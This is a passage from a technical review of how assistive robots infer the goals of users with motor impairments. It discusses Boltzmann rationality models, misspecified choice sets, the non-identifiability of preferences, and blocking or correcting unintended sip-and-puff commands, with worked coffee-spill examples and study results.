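The robot could instead fit $\beta$ to each person, as Jain did. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by giving people a known reward to pursue and finding the $\beta$ that best explained their behaviour. In simulations where all the error was random, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one. In simulations of people with systematic biases, fitting $\beta$ helped when they were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were over-optimistic. It also often did much worse than a model that included the actual bias.

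In the coffee example, the user would be told to keep the cup upright during such a calibration, and would still spill 75%. With five options, the Boltzmann model gives this result a probability of 1.7% at $\beta=5$ and 20% at $\beta=0$, and no positive $\beta$ gives it a higher probability than zero does. The fitted $\beta$ is therefore 0, so the robot treats the person's demonstrations as random and learns nothing from them. That is better than learning the opposite of what the user wants, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low $\beta$. But the robot then ignores the one thing the user managed to show, that they spilled 75% when they could have spilled it all. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude more generally in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that a model that cannot explain what people do when their reward is known cannot recover an unknown reward from what they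 do.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which assuming random error when the real error was systematic made inference much worse. A model that assumed the right kind of error often did far better than the Boltzmann model, even if it had the size of the error wrong. This suggests that an assistive robot could benefit from modelling a user's limit before anyone has measured it exactly, although the coffee example shows that an estimate may have to be quite close to be useful.

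### Why watching may not be enough

A robot cannot learn a user's choice set and reward together by watching the user without further assumptions. This follows from a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person by a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, habits and mistakes. The choice set can count as part of the planner. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

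At least four accounts therefore fit a user who always spills 75% of the coffee:

| What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| To keep the cup upright | Does the best they can, which is 75% |
| Nothing in particular | Makes the same movement whatever they want |
| Exactly this movement | Carries it out perfectly |
| To spill the coffee | Always picks the worst option they have |

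Under the Boltzmann formula, the user's behavior cannot rule out the last account, even though it looks absurd. The formula depends only on the product $\beta r$, so a user with $\beta=5$ who wants the cup upright behaves exactly like a user with $\beta=-5$ who wants to spill it.

More observation does not help, since the theorem holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner. By this measure, "wants exactly this movement" is among the simplest explanations, and reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation adds almost no complexity. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would find sensible are more complex than the trivial ones. They conclude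 that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot get from observation alone.

The theorem allows any planner, but a designer can reasonably rule out most of them. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive, for example, rules out a user who always picks the worst option. That still leaves an assistive robot with two ordinary explanations for a tilted cup. The user may want the cup level but be unable to keep it level, or may be able to keep it level but be happy with the tilt.

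With enough assumptions, a robot can tell even these cases apart from behaviour, but its conclusion depends on which rewards its designer allowed. Suppose the only rewards it considers are "keep it upright" and "spill it", and it assigns a 10% probability to the user being able to spill only 75% or 100% of the cup. After one demonstration at 75%, the probability of "keep it upright" is 31%, and after three it is 84%, because a fully able user who liked spilling would usually have spilled the whole cup. Now suppose the designer adds a third reward, with a value of 1 for spilling exactly 75% and 0 for anything else. A fully able user with this reward would spill 75% with a probability of 97%, compared with 78% for a limited user who wants the cup upright, so each repetition is now evidence for the able user over the limited one.

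Economists have the same problem when they infer what people like from what they buy. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, warns that the basic argument from choices to preferences "breaks down when choice sets are unobserved". In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Molinari describes cases in which choices depend entirely on what was available and reveal nothing about preferences. According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), economists have usually separated preferences from the options people consider by restricting what people may prefer, restricting which options they may consider, or relying on particular kinds of variation in the data. Barseghyan and colleagues mention two things that can help, and both carry over to robots: separate information about the choice sets, and a factor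 that changes what people can choose without changing what they want.

### What could tell them apart

The design of the interface is the easiest separate information to obtain. Nobody can steer diagonally with a sip-and-puff device, so a robot can exclude diagonals from the choices it assumes are available to the user before it has any data on that person. This accounts only for limits that all users of the device share, which do not include the tight muscle in the joystick example.

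The robot needs to measure the user's physical limits. It can ask the user to push in each direction, or to keep an empty cup level, and record what happens. Because the robot set the goal, a failure suggests inability rather than preference. The result may not hold later in the day, when the user is tired.

Sensors can also measure ability during a task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, built a wearable robot that helps bend the elbow. When the arm leaves the expected path, the person may have a new target or may lack the strength to stay on that path. The software treats continued pushing against the robot's help as a sign of a new target. If the muscles produce less force than their electrical activity should, the software treats that as a sign of too little strength. It uses a number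 between 0 and 1 to represent how much of the deviation it attributes to a new target.

Nine healthy people reached for targets at three heights, sometimes with weights on their wrists. The software received neither the height nor the weight. For the middle target without a weight, the number averaged 0.49. Adding weights lowered it to about 0.4, and moving the target without adding weights raised it to about 0.6. These shifts were in the right direction but modest, and a weight on a healthy wrist only approximates an impairment. The method also needs a muscle that the user can activate, which someone with a high spinal cord injury may not have.

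A changed interface can provide the other kind of help, since it changes what the user can do and should not change what they want. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a learner chooses the conditions for each demonstration. If the conditions never change, some parts of the reward can stay unknown however many demonstrations the learner sees. One reason is that the reward may concern situations that nobody can reach under those conditions, just as the coffee user cannot get the cup level. Their method first tries each available set of conditions, then chooses those that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

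Suppose a new joystick lets the coffee user produce any of the five spill amounts. If they now keep the cup level, the odds for "keep it upright" rise by a factor of 148. If they still spill 75%, the earlier figure of 7.6% is now correct, because the user really has all five options. But this test works only if the robot has an accurate model of what the new joystick lets this user do. Villin and colleagues likewise assume that they know how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not make this assumption.

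The robot can also check its choice set with the user, as Freedman and colleagues suggest, for instance by asking whether the user could have kept the cup level. Or it can show the user two movements and ask which is better. This avoids the problem of the unknown choice set, because the robot supplies both options and the user needs only enough control to answer. In a small study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls, which made good demonstrations difficult, but they chose between pairs of routes almost perfectly. If the coffee user chooses a level cup over one that spills 75%, and $\beta$ is again 5, that answer raises the mistaken robot's probability for "keep it upright" from 7.6% to 77.7%.

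## Is it safer to underestimate or overestimate what a user can do?

A robot will rarely know exactly what a user can do, so its designer has to decide whether to risk underestimating or overestimating it. The two papers that address this most directly give opposite advice. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming that the user can do less, while Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. People with motor impairments often can't make the movement they would like best, and when they can't, the case for assuming less is stronger. But it holds only if the robot compares the user's movement with alternatives that this user could actually have made.

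### The case for underestimating

Jonnavittula and Losey begin with three simplifying assumptions. First, the user is perfectly rational, so they always give the best demonstration they can. In the Boltzmann model, this means that $\beta$ is infinite. Second, the robot's choice set contains that demonstration, which the robot can easily ensure by adding what it has just seen. Third, no two demonstrations earn the same reward, so one is always best.

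Under these assumptions, a demonstration has probability 1 under every reward for which it is the best option in the robot's set, and probability 0 under every other reward. Each demonstration therefore rules out the rewards in the second group and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Four results follow.

Overestimating what a user can do makes the robot too confident, and underestimating it makes the robot too cautious. The robot keeps a reward only if, under that reward, the user's demonstration beats every other option the robot thinks the user had. Overestimating the user adds options, which can only rule out more rewards, so the robot ends up with the same rewards as if it had known the true set of options, or fewer. Underestimating removes options, so it ends up with the same rewards or more. Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the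 belief, which is low when a few rewards hold most of the probability. Having fewer rewards lowers the entropy if all the rewards start out equally probable, but may not if one starts out much more probable than the rest.

In the worst case, overestimating what a user can do teaches the robot the wrong reward. The coffee user wants the cup upright but spills 75%, the least they can manage. If the robot assumes they could also hold the cup level, then spilling 75% is not the best option for someone who wants it upright, so the robot gives the reward for an upright cup a probability of 0. If the robot's list includes a reward for spilling exactly 75%, that is the only reward left, and it gets a probability of 1. More demonstrations cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of 0.

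At worst, a robot that underestimates what the user can do learns nothing. If it assumes the user could only have given the demonstration they gave, that demonstration is the best option under every reward, so the robot's belief about the reward doesn't change. But underestimating never rules out the true reward, because the best of everything the user can do is also the best of any smaller set that contains it.

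The last result concerns a tempting shortcut. A robot could wait for the user to show what they can do and count only those demonstrations as the choice set. The trouble is that people who are trying to teach a task avoid their worse options, and the robot needs those for comparison. Here Jonnavittula and Losey return to a user with a finite $\beta$, and scale the rewards so that the worst option earns 0 and the best earns 1. The worst option is most likely to appear when only one option earns 1 and all the others earn 0, and even then its probability in a single demonstration is just $1/(e^{\beta}+|\Xi_H|-1)$, where $|\Xi_H|$ is the number of options the user has. Over $N$ demonstrations this gives

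$$P(\text{worst option appears})\le 1-\left[\frac{|\Xi_H|-2+e^{\beta}}{|\Xi_H|-1+e^{\beta}}\right]^{N}$$

In their example, a user can either tilt the mug or turn it over completely, with $\beta=5$. Since $e^5$ is 148.4, the user turns the mug over in one demonstration out of 149.4 on average. The probability that this never happens in 50 demonstrations is $(148.4/149.4)^{50}=0.715$, so the probability that it happens at least once is 28.5%, which they round to 29%. The user would have to give 104 demonstrations for that probability to exceed 50%. Until the user turns the mug over, a robot that simply waits has nothing else to compare the tilted mug with.

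### Noisier, sparser and steadier copies

Since users won't show their worse options, Jonnavittula and Losey's software generates some by making altered copies of each demonstration, which it adds to the originals. A noisy copy bends the path a little at random, as if the user had pressed the joystick up when they meant right. A sparse copy is the movement that would have resulted if the user had given less input, and a steady copy is the movement that would have resulted if they had changed their input less from moment to moment.

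To make a sparse copy, the software looks for the sequence of inputs $U$ that minimises

$$\|\xi-g(U)\|^2+\lambda\|U\|_1^2$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration and $g(U)$ is the movement that the inputs $U$ would produce. The first term keeps the copy close to the demonstration, the second penalises the total amount of input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a steady copy, the second term instead adds up the squared changes from each input to the next. The demonstrations and their copies then form the choice set, and the robot applies Bayes' rule as before. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that someone has to tune settings such as $\lambda$, perhaps again for each new environment.

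The method in effect treats effort as a sign of intention. Suppose that moving the arm across the table tips the cup unless the user keeps correcting it. A sparse copy of the user's demonstration leaves out some corrections and spills more, so the comparison favours "keep it upright", even if the user spilled most of the coffee. Now suppose that the arm holds the cup level by itself, and the user turns it over on purpose to pour. The sparse copy leaves out the turn and the cup stays level, so the comparison favours pouring. The inference depends on what would have happened if the user had done less, so the method doesn't treat every spill as an accident.

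### Four simulations and ten students

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users with built-in limits, in four tasks. In one, the user steers a point to a target while avoiding lava, but can see only a short distance around the point. Two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a craft on the moon, come from a standard collection of test problems, and in these the user cannot change their input as often as they would like. In the fourth, three race cars drive through an obstacle course at once, and the user can control only one at a time.

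The experiments compared the full method with three others. An ideal robot was given the user's true choice set. A second robot used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring rewards from demonstrations, and assumed that the user could have given any demonstration. A third used noisy copies of the user's demonstrations but no sparse or steady ones. Across a range of $\beta$ values, the standard robot was more confident than the ideal one, and both robots that used copies were less confident, as the theory predicts. The full method used the simulated users' flawed demonstrations to recover what they wanted.

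Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, then taught three tasks to a seven-jointed arm made by the firm Franka Emika. They steered it with a two-axis joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each task:

| Task | What stood in the user's way |
|---|---|
| Drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle | The arm had to turn to get round the obstacle, but the user could only control the position of its hand |
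| Stack a marker carefully | The researchers added random noise to the arm's motion |
| Carry coffee upright | Moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup |

The standard method, the version with only noisy copies, and the full method each learned from these demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey measured how far the learned reward weights were from the true ones, and the regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. The standard method learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. The version with only noisy copies failed to recover what people had meant, but the full method came close to the true weights and produced nearly optimal movements. The students did not know which method was which, and rated the full one significantly higher than both others (p < 0.01) on questions such as whether the robot had learned their objective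 and whether they would use it again.

These results favour the method, but all three tasks were ones where a robot that accounts for people's limits should do well, because the user wanted something better than they could demonstrate. No task had a capable user making an odd movement on purpose, so the study could not measure how often the method would "correct" a movement the user intended. The limits were also artificial and the same for everyone, whereas real impairments differ from person to person and sometimes from hour to hour.

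### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify errors by whether the robot's set is smaller than the user's, is larger, or only overlaps with it, and by whether the user can reach the best option across both sets. A smaller set contains only options the user can reach, which rules out one of the six combinations and leaves five classes.

Freedman and colleagues tested these classes in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. A traveller starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The robot is given the goal's value but has to learn the value of avoiding lava and of taking fewer steps. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets. In each trial, a simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot interpreted it using its mistaken set. Regret is the reward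 lost compared with a robot that used the correct set, so it is negative if the mistake helps.

| Robot's set | Best option within the user's reach? | Effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the user's | Yes | Mostly too high | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Mostly too low | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | Mostly too high | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Mostly too low | 0.228 |
| Overlapping | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

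The overlapping set is so harmful in the last row because the user's demonstration can be the worst option in it. When it is, the robot concludes that the user was trying to do badly. A larger set avoids this because it includes everything the user could have done, so if the user had any choice, it contains something worse than what they chose.

The coffee example can produce the same error. The user can spill 75% or 100% and spills 75%, but the robot considers only 0% and 75%. With $\beta=5$,

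$$P(75\%\mid\text{upright})=\frac{e^{-3.75}}{e^{0}+e^{-3.75}}=0.023 \qquad P(75\%\mid\text{spill})=\frac{e^{3.75}}{e^{0}+e^{3.75}}=0.977$$

and "keep it upright" gets a probability of 2.3%. Other mistaken sets do less damage:

| Spills the robot considers | Relation to the user's true set | Probability of "keep it upright" |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 100% | The same | 77.7% |
| 75% | Smaller | 50.0% |
| 0, 75, 100% | Larger | 9.3% |
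| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | Larger | 7.6% |
| 0, 75% | Overlapping | 2.3% |

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set because it makes the disastrous overlap less likely, and because mean regret was slightly negative when the robot's set was larger and the best option was within reach. The table supports the point about overlap: adding the 100% spill to the robot's set raises the figure from 2.3% to 9.3%. But removing the level cup, which the user could never have managed, raises it to 50%.

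The average regret of 2.059 in the last row reflects a rare, severe failure more than a typical one. The median regret was zero in every class, so at least half the trials in that row caused no loss. The worst trial had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the average. Without it, the mean would be about 1.07, which is still well above the other classes.

### Why the two papers disagree

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that underestimating the user lowers the robot's confidence, while Freedman and colleagues found that smaller choice sets usually raised it. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about $\beta$. In the proofs, the robot treats the user as perfectly rational, so it matters only whether the demonstration is better than an alternative, not by how much. The simulated person in the grids also chose perfectly, but the robot treated them as a Boltzmann user who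 might have made a mistake. An alternative that is almost as good as the demonstration then weakens the evidence, so leaving it out makes the evidence look stronger.

Suppose the coffee user could have spilled 75%, 80% or 100% of the coffee, and spilled 75%. With $\beta=5$, a robot that knows all three options assigns a 73.7% probability to the user wanting the cup kept upright. Underestimating what the user can do may raise or lower this probability. It rises to 77.7% if the robot leaves out the 80% spill, and falls to 56.2% if it leaves out the 100% spill. If $\beta$ were infinite, the robot would be certain in all three cases that the user wanted the cup upright.

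That cannot be the whole explanation, since Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations also used finite values of $\beta$, and the robot that overestimated the user was still the overconfident one. How the sets were chosen probably matters too. Freedman and colleagues drew both sets at random from demonstrations that were each the best possible under some reward, so the sets contained no clumsy movements and their omissions were random. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated users lacked options for reasons such as slow reactions, and the alternatives their robot considered were mostly clumsier versions of what the user did. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are unrealistic.

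The papers also differ on whether the user can achieve the best option, and this difference matters most when choosing between their recommendations. When the user can achieve it, every option that a larger set adds is worse than the one they chose. Adding worse options can be useful, and Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm is designed to do so. The harm comes from adding a better option that the user could not have carried out. The size of the set therefore matters less than the kind of option the robot adds to it.

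Read this way, the grid results give little support to assuming that the user has a large set of options when the best one is out of reach. A robot that included the unreachable option had a mean regret of 0.228. A robot that considers only some of the things the user can do belongs in the first row of the table, where mean regret was 0.04. The trials varied too much for this difference to prove anything, but it suggests that underestimating is safer.

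Freedman and colleagues also tested a limit that real people might have. The simulated person assumed that every route must end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests it. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava by never going to the goal. This extra route led to a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the average for random sets of the same class.

They also prove that regret averages out to zero if each pair of sets is equally likely in either order and the person would give the same demonstration from either set. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of their table mirror each other. But the coffee user does not meet the second condition, because they would have chosen a level cup if it had been among their options.

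### Which setting is closer to motor impairment?

A motor impairment often prevents a user from taking the best option, in the same way each time. Jonnavittula and Losey study this situation, while the most favourable results for assuming a large set of possible actions come from users who could already take the best option available. A small set is also easier to correct, because when the user does something the robot had thought impossible, the robot can add it to the set.

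Underestimating can still lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a fully able user wants to empty a cup but stops at 75% by mistake. A robot that considers only 75% and 100% assigns a probability of 77.7% to "keep it upright," when the correct figure for this user is 7.6%. The proofs exclude such cases by assuming that users never make mistakes. That assumption poorly describes people with tremor or spasms, who make random errors in addition to having limits on what they can do.

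A robot that learns nothing from the user's input also causes problems. In the joystick example, an able user who wants the bowl pushes forward three times, which should give odds of 8 to 1 for the bowl. A robot that assumes this user can only push forward stays at even odds and gives less help. A user who tires easily may then have to do more of the steering or give more demonstrations. This is still better than pulling towards the wrong object, but it may make someone give up on the task.

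The more serious problem is that the algorithm may overestimate the user's abilities instead. Steady copies rest on the assumption that holding an input constant is easier than changing it, but for someone with a tremor, holding it constant may be the hard part. If a steady hand would have kept the cup level, the steady copy is a level cup that this user could not have produced. That copy and the user's own 75% spill form the overlapping set from the coffee example, which gives "keep it upright" 2.3%. A designer should therefore check each kind of copy against the person's abilities, and leave out the steady ones for a user who cannot hold still.

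### Evidence from economics and later robotics

Economists call the Boltzmann formula the multinomial logit, and they have studied the same two errors. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times from up to five options. The true weight on the feature people cared about was 2. When 10% of people had only four options but the analyst assumed that everyone had five, the estimated weight was 0.22 too low on average. When half had only four, it was 0.72 too low. In another set of simulations, 10% of people lacked the option they would have liked best. The estimate was 0.35 too low if that option was slightly better than the next one, and 0.74 too low if it was much better. As with the coffee, wrongly assuming that an option was available does the most harm when the person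 would have strongly preferred it.

Leaving options out can be harmless in this model, because the relative probability of two options does not depend on what else is available. But Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that not every smaller set is harmless. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, agree and add the condition that the analyst must arrive at the same set whichever of its members the person chose.

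A set made only of worse copies breaks this condition. Suppose a robot compares each demonstration only with larger spills. If the user spills 75%, the robot compares that with 100%, and the probability of "keep it upright" rises to 77.7%. If the user spills 100%, there is no larger spill to compare, so the robot learns nothing. A single demonstration can therefore raise the probability that the user wants the cup upright, but never the probability that they want to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm partly avoids this problem because it pools all the demonstrations and copies into one set, so a user who demonstrates both the 75% and 100% spills gets a fair comparison. It also doesn't always generate larger spills, as the pouring example shows. Crawford and colleagues found no visible bias in simulations that broke the condition, but their sets consisted of people's past choices, not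 worse copies.

Later robotics research adds to the evidence against overestimating, though mostly indirectly. In one simulation in *Human irrationality*, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to a poor reward nearby because they cannot see a better one further off. Under a standard Boltzmann model, which assumes they saw both, this choice implies that the better reward can't be worth much more to them.

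Ghosal and colleagues prove that this kind of error gets worse as $\beta$ rises. If the robot's set contains an option better than the user's choice by a reward difference of $d$, the probability of the user's choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta d}$. For the coffee user and a level cup, $d$ is 0.75, so this probability is at most 2.4% at $\beta=5$ and 0.06% at $\beta=10$. A designer who prefers a large choice set should therefore avoid a high $\beta$, although a low $\beta$ only reduces the robot's confidence in the wrong answer and doesn't correct it.

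It is less clear how exact the robot's model has to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in a model of human behaviour can in theory cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, which is encouraging when a user's limits can only be measured roughly. A mistake about the choice set is not necessarily a small error in this sense, though, since adding just the level cup to the true set takes the coffee robot from 77.7% to 9.3%.

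None of the later methods compares small and large choice sets for people with motor impairments, so they don't settle the dispute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Freedman and colleagues' finding that some errors do great harm and others none, but doesn't repeat their advice. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, keep the idea of a small set. They train a neural network to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it, and participants in their study preferred this approach to other learning methods. But those participants taught the robot by moving its arm by hand, which many users of assistive arms cannot do.

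The software in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) uses alternative actions to infer what the user may have meant, rather than what else they could have done. It considers all actions within a certain distance of the one it saw and looks for the simplest consistent behaviour within those bounds. The designer sets a short distance for experts and a longer one for beginners. With demonstrations from 20 people, this worked better than copying what they did. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the choice set by rewarding progress towards the goal, whatever commands produced it.

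*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for help when demonstrations leave something unclear. If a feature of the movement, such as the angle of the cup, varies widely between demonstrations, the robot treats it as uncertain and requests a demonstration that addresses it. If the feature hardly varies, the robot assumes that the user has already shown what they want. This works for random errors, but a fixed physical limit also produces very similar demonstrations. If a user spilled 75% every time, the robot would assume they wanted to and would not ask for help.

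## Can the robot recover the command the user meant to give?

The methods so far all infer what the user wants from the measured command. If the user breathes out harder than intended, the robot bases its inference on a command the user didn't mean to give.

A robot can often work out the intended command if it has a record of how the person's inputs tend to go wrong and a good estimate of what they want to do next. A short test can supply the record. The estimate is much harder to get, and systems built since 2020 differ mainly in what they use instead.

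### Wanted action, intended command, measured command

Gopinath and colleagues first released their model in July 2020. It links the intended and measured commands to the action the user wants from the robot, such as moving forward or changing mode. A sip-and-puff user has four actions to choose from (moving either way along the current direction, or switching either way around a ring of modes) and four kinds of breath to produce them.

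The robot observes only the measured command, and uses Bayes' rule to work back to the wanted action:

$$P(a\mid m)\;\propto\;P(a)\sum_{i}P(m\mid i)\,P(i\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the user wants, $i$ is the intended command, and $m$ is the measured command. The sum runs over every breath the user might have meant.

The factor $P(i\mid a)$ describes the user's memory of the controls. Someone who wants the next mode but mixes up the two hard breaths will intend a hard sip, and may perform it perfectly. To measure this factor, Gopinath and colleagues taught people the controls, then showed them a picture of an action and gave them five seconds to choose the breath for it. People repeated the training and the test until they reached a minimum standard.

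The factor $P(m\mid i)$ describes how the breath the sensor registers differs from the breath the user means. Motor impairment, stress or faulty equipment can all cause a mismatch. In this test, a screen showed the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and the person had five seconds to produce it, with no feedback. Counting how often each prompt led to each reading gives the distribution $P(m\mid i)$.

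The remaining factor, $P(a)$, comes from the user's policy, which is how they choose their next action given where the robot is and what their goal is. Gopinath and colleagues had no such test for this. They argue that practice brings most people close to the best policy for a task, and people in their experiment had to follow a marked path, so the best next action was always clear. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues later wrote that the user's policy is easy to learn in a simulation but hard to learn in the real world.

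Because the distortion test records each kind of slip separately, the model can represent systematic faults as well as random ones. If a person's soft puffs nearly always register as hard, a hard reading is weak evidence of which puff they meant. The Boltzmann model's $\beta$ cannot represent such a fault, which is one way choice-set errors arise.

A pilot study suggests treating the user's memory as a separate factor. Gopinath and colleagues had people play two computer games with a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff. One game measured how well they followed a path and the other how fast they responded to a prompt. When the researchers restricted the joystick and the head array to the sip-and-puff's command scheme, people did worse with both, and the differences between the three interfaces largely disappeared. A sip-and-puff therefore seems to be difficult more because of its scheme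 of modes than because of the breathing.

### One hard puff

Suppose a sip-and-puff registers a hard puff. The user wanted either to move the hand, which takes a soft puff, or to switch mode, which takes a hard one, and they remember which is which. In the distortion test, 30% of this person's soft puffs registered as hard, and so did 90% of their hard ones. From the position of the hand, the robot gives "move" a prior probability of 0.8. Then

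$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{hard})=\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9}=\frac{0.24}{0.42}=57\%$$

With a prior of 0.95, the same puff gives

$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{hard})=\frac{0.95\times0.3}{0.95\times0.3+0.05\times0.9}=\frac{0.285}{0.330}=86\%$$

The reading is three times as likely if the user meant "switch mode" (0.9) as if they meant "move" (0.3). "Move" is therefore the more probable command only if its prior probability is above 0.75, or odds of more than 3 to 1.

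The robot now has to decide whether to interfere. Gopinath and colleagues' software does so only if the inferred command differs from the measured one and the entropy of the belief is below a set threshold. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when the two are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. With a threshold of 0.9, the hard puff has these results:

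| Prior for "move" | "Move" after the hard puff | Entropy (bits) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.81 | Switches mode, since that is also its best guess |
| 0.80 | 57% | 0.99 | Switches mode, since it is too unsure to interfere |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.81 | Overrides the puff |
| 0.95 | 86% | 0.57 | Overrides the puff |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.19 | Overrides the puff |

When the robot calculates a 57% probability that the user meant to move, it doesn't override the command. This is reasonable because an override would be wrong 43% of the time, and the user can at least predict what an uncorrected breath will do. The robot starts overriding commands once the prior exceeds about 0.87.

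Nejati Javaremi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 on a scale where 1 is complete uncertainty. This is less strict than it looks if the software counts all four actions. Complete uncertainty is then 2 bits, so a belief split 57% to 43% between two actions, with nothing left for the other two, scores only 0.49. That is well below the threshold, so the robot would override the user even though it only slightly favors one action over the other.

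The table also shows how much the result depends on the prior. Suppose the robot's 0.95 is wrong, and the user wants to switch mode half the time at this point in the task. Three-quarters of their hard puffs are then deliberate, and the robot overrides every one of them. The user can't prevent this by blowing more carefully, because a clean hard puff and a botched soft one produce the same reading. Repeating the puff doesn't help either, unless the software changes its prior in response.

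Uncertainty about the user's memory increases this dependence. If the person mixes up the soft and hard puffs 10% of the time, a hard reading is weaker evidence of what they wanted. The probability of "move" then rises from 57% to 63% with the lower prior and from 86% to 89% with the higher one. Less reliable input leaves the robot's conclusion closer to its prior, so a good prior matters most for the people who most need this kind of help.

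### Blocking or correcting

When the robot decides that a command was unintended, it can block the command or correct it by carrying out the one it inferred the user meant. Gopinath and colleagues first compared the two on simulated users who followed a path with one to three turns. The simulated users needed the fewest steps with correction, more with blocking, and the most with no assistance. The differences shrank as their memory of the controls got worse.

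Ten people then steered a simulated point with a sip-and-puff device. The point could move left and right, move up and down, or rotate, with a separate control mode for each. They had to follow a marked path and turn the point to a given angle at one of the corners, within 50 seconds and with as few mode switches as possible. Every trial began in a mode other than the one they needed first. Each person did twelve trials without assistance, twelve with blocking and twelve with correction, for a total of 360 trials.

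Correction gave the shortest times and significantly improved the success rate and how close the point ended up to its target. In successful trials with either kind of assistance, people used five mode switches, the fewest possible. Without assistance, some used up to three times as many. Correction also significantly reduced the workload people reported.

Users took longest with blocking, even longer than with no assistance. Gopinath and colleagues think this probably happened because the three modes form a ring, so two switches in the wrong direction lead to the same mode as one in the right direction. An unassisted user who confused the directions and kept going would soon reach the right mode by accident. With blocking, the software stopped the same wrong breath each time, so the user stayed in the same mode. A user may also mistake a blocked breath for one the sensor missed, and so repeat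 it.

People nevertheless rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no assistance, and strongly preferred correction to both. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking could train someone who is still learning the interface, since the robot moves only when the user gets the command right. They suggest correction could help someone whose skill has stopped improving, or who has a recent injury and wants to start using the device before mastering it.

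The experiment tests what to do about unintended commands better than it tests how to recognise them. Gopinath and colleagues write that their system blocks every input that doesn't correspond to the best action. On a marked path, the best action is nearly always what the user wants. A program that ignored the type of breath and took the next correct step whenever the user blew would probably have done about as well. In a kitchen, the user might want to go a different way, and these results don't show whether the robot would let them.

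### Two people and a real arm

By 2023, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues had moved the method to a seven-jointed JACO arm. Since they could not know the user's policy, they replaced it with a safety rule. The software calculates where the measured command would take the robot's hand. The robot carries out the command unless the hand would hit a known object, in which case the software treats the command as unintended and looks for another.

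The software starts by giving every possible action the same weight, then sets the weight of the unsafe one to zero. It lowers the weight of the previous action if the user's last breath input came long ago, and raises it if that input came very recently or was a command to move. The action with the highest weight then goes into the same inference as before, together with the user's measured memory and distortion. If the entropy is low enough, the robot carries out the inferred command. Otherwise it blocks the measured one, whereas under the earlier rule it let the user's command through in doubtful cases.

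The two people with cervical spinal cord injuries whose unassisted attempts appeared earlier also moved the cup from shelf to table with this assistance, twice each:

| | Woman, 40: unassisted | Woman, 40: assisted | Man, 58: unassisted | Man, 58: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Mode switches | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
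| Time (seconds) | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |
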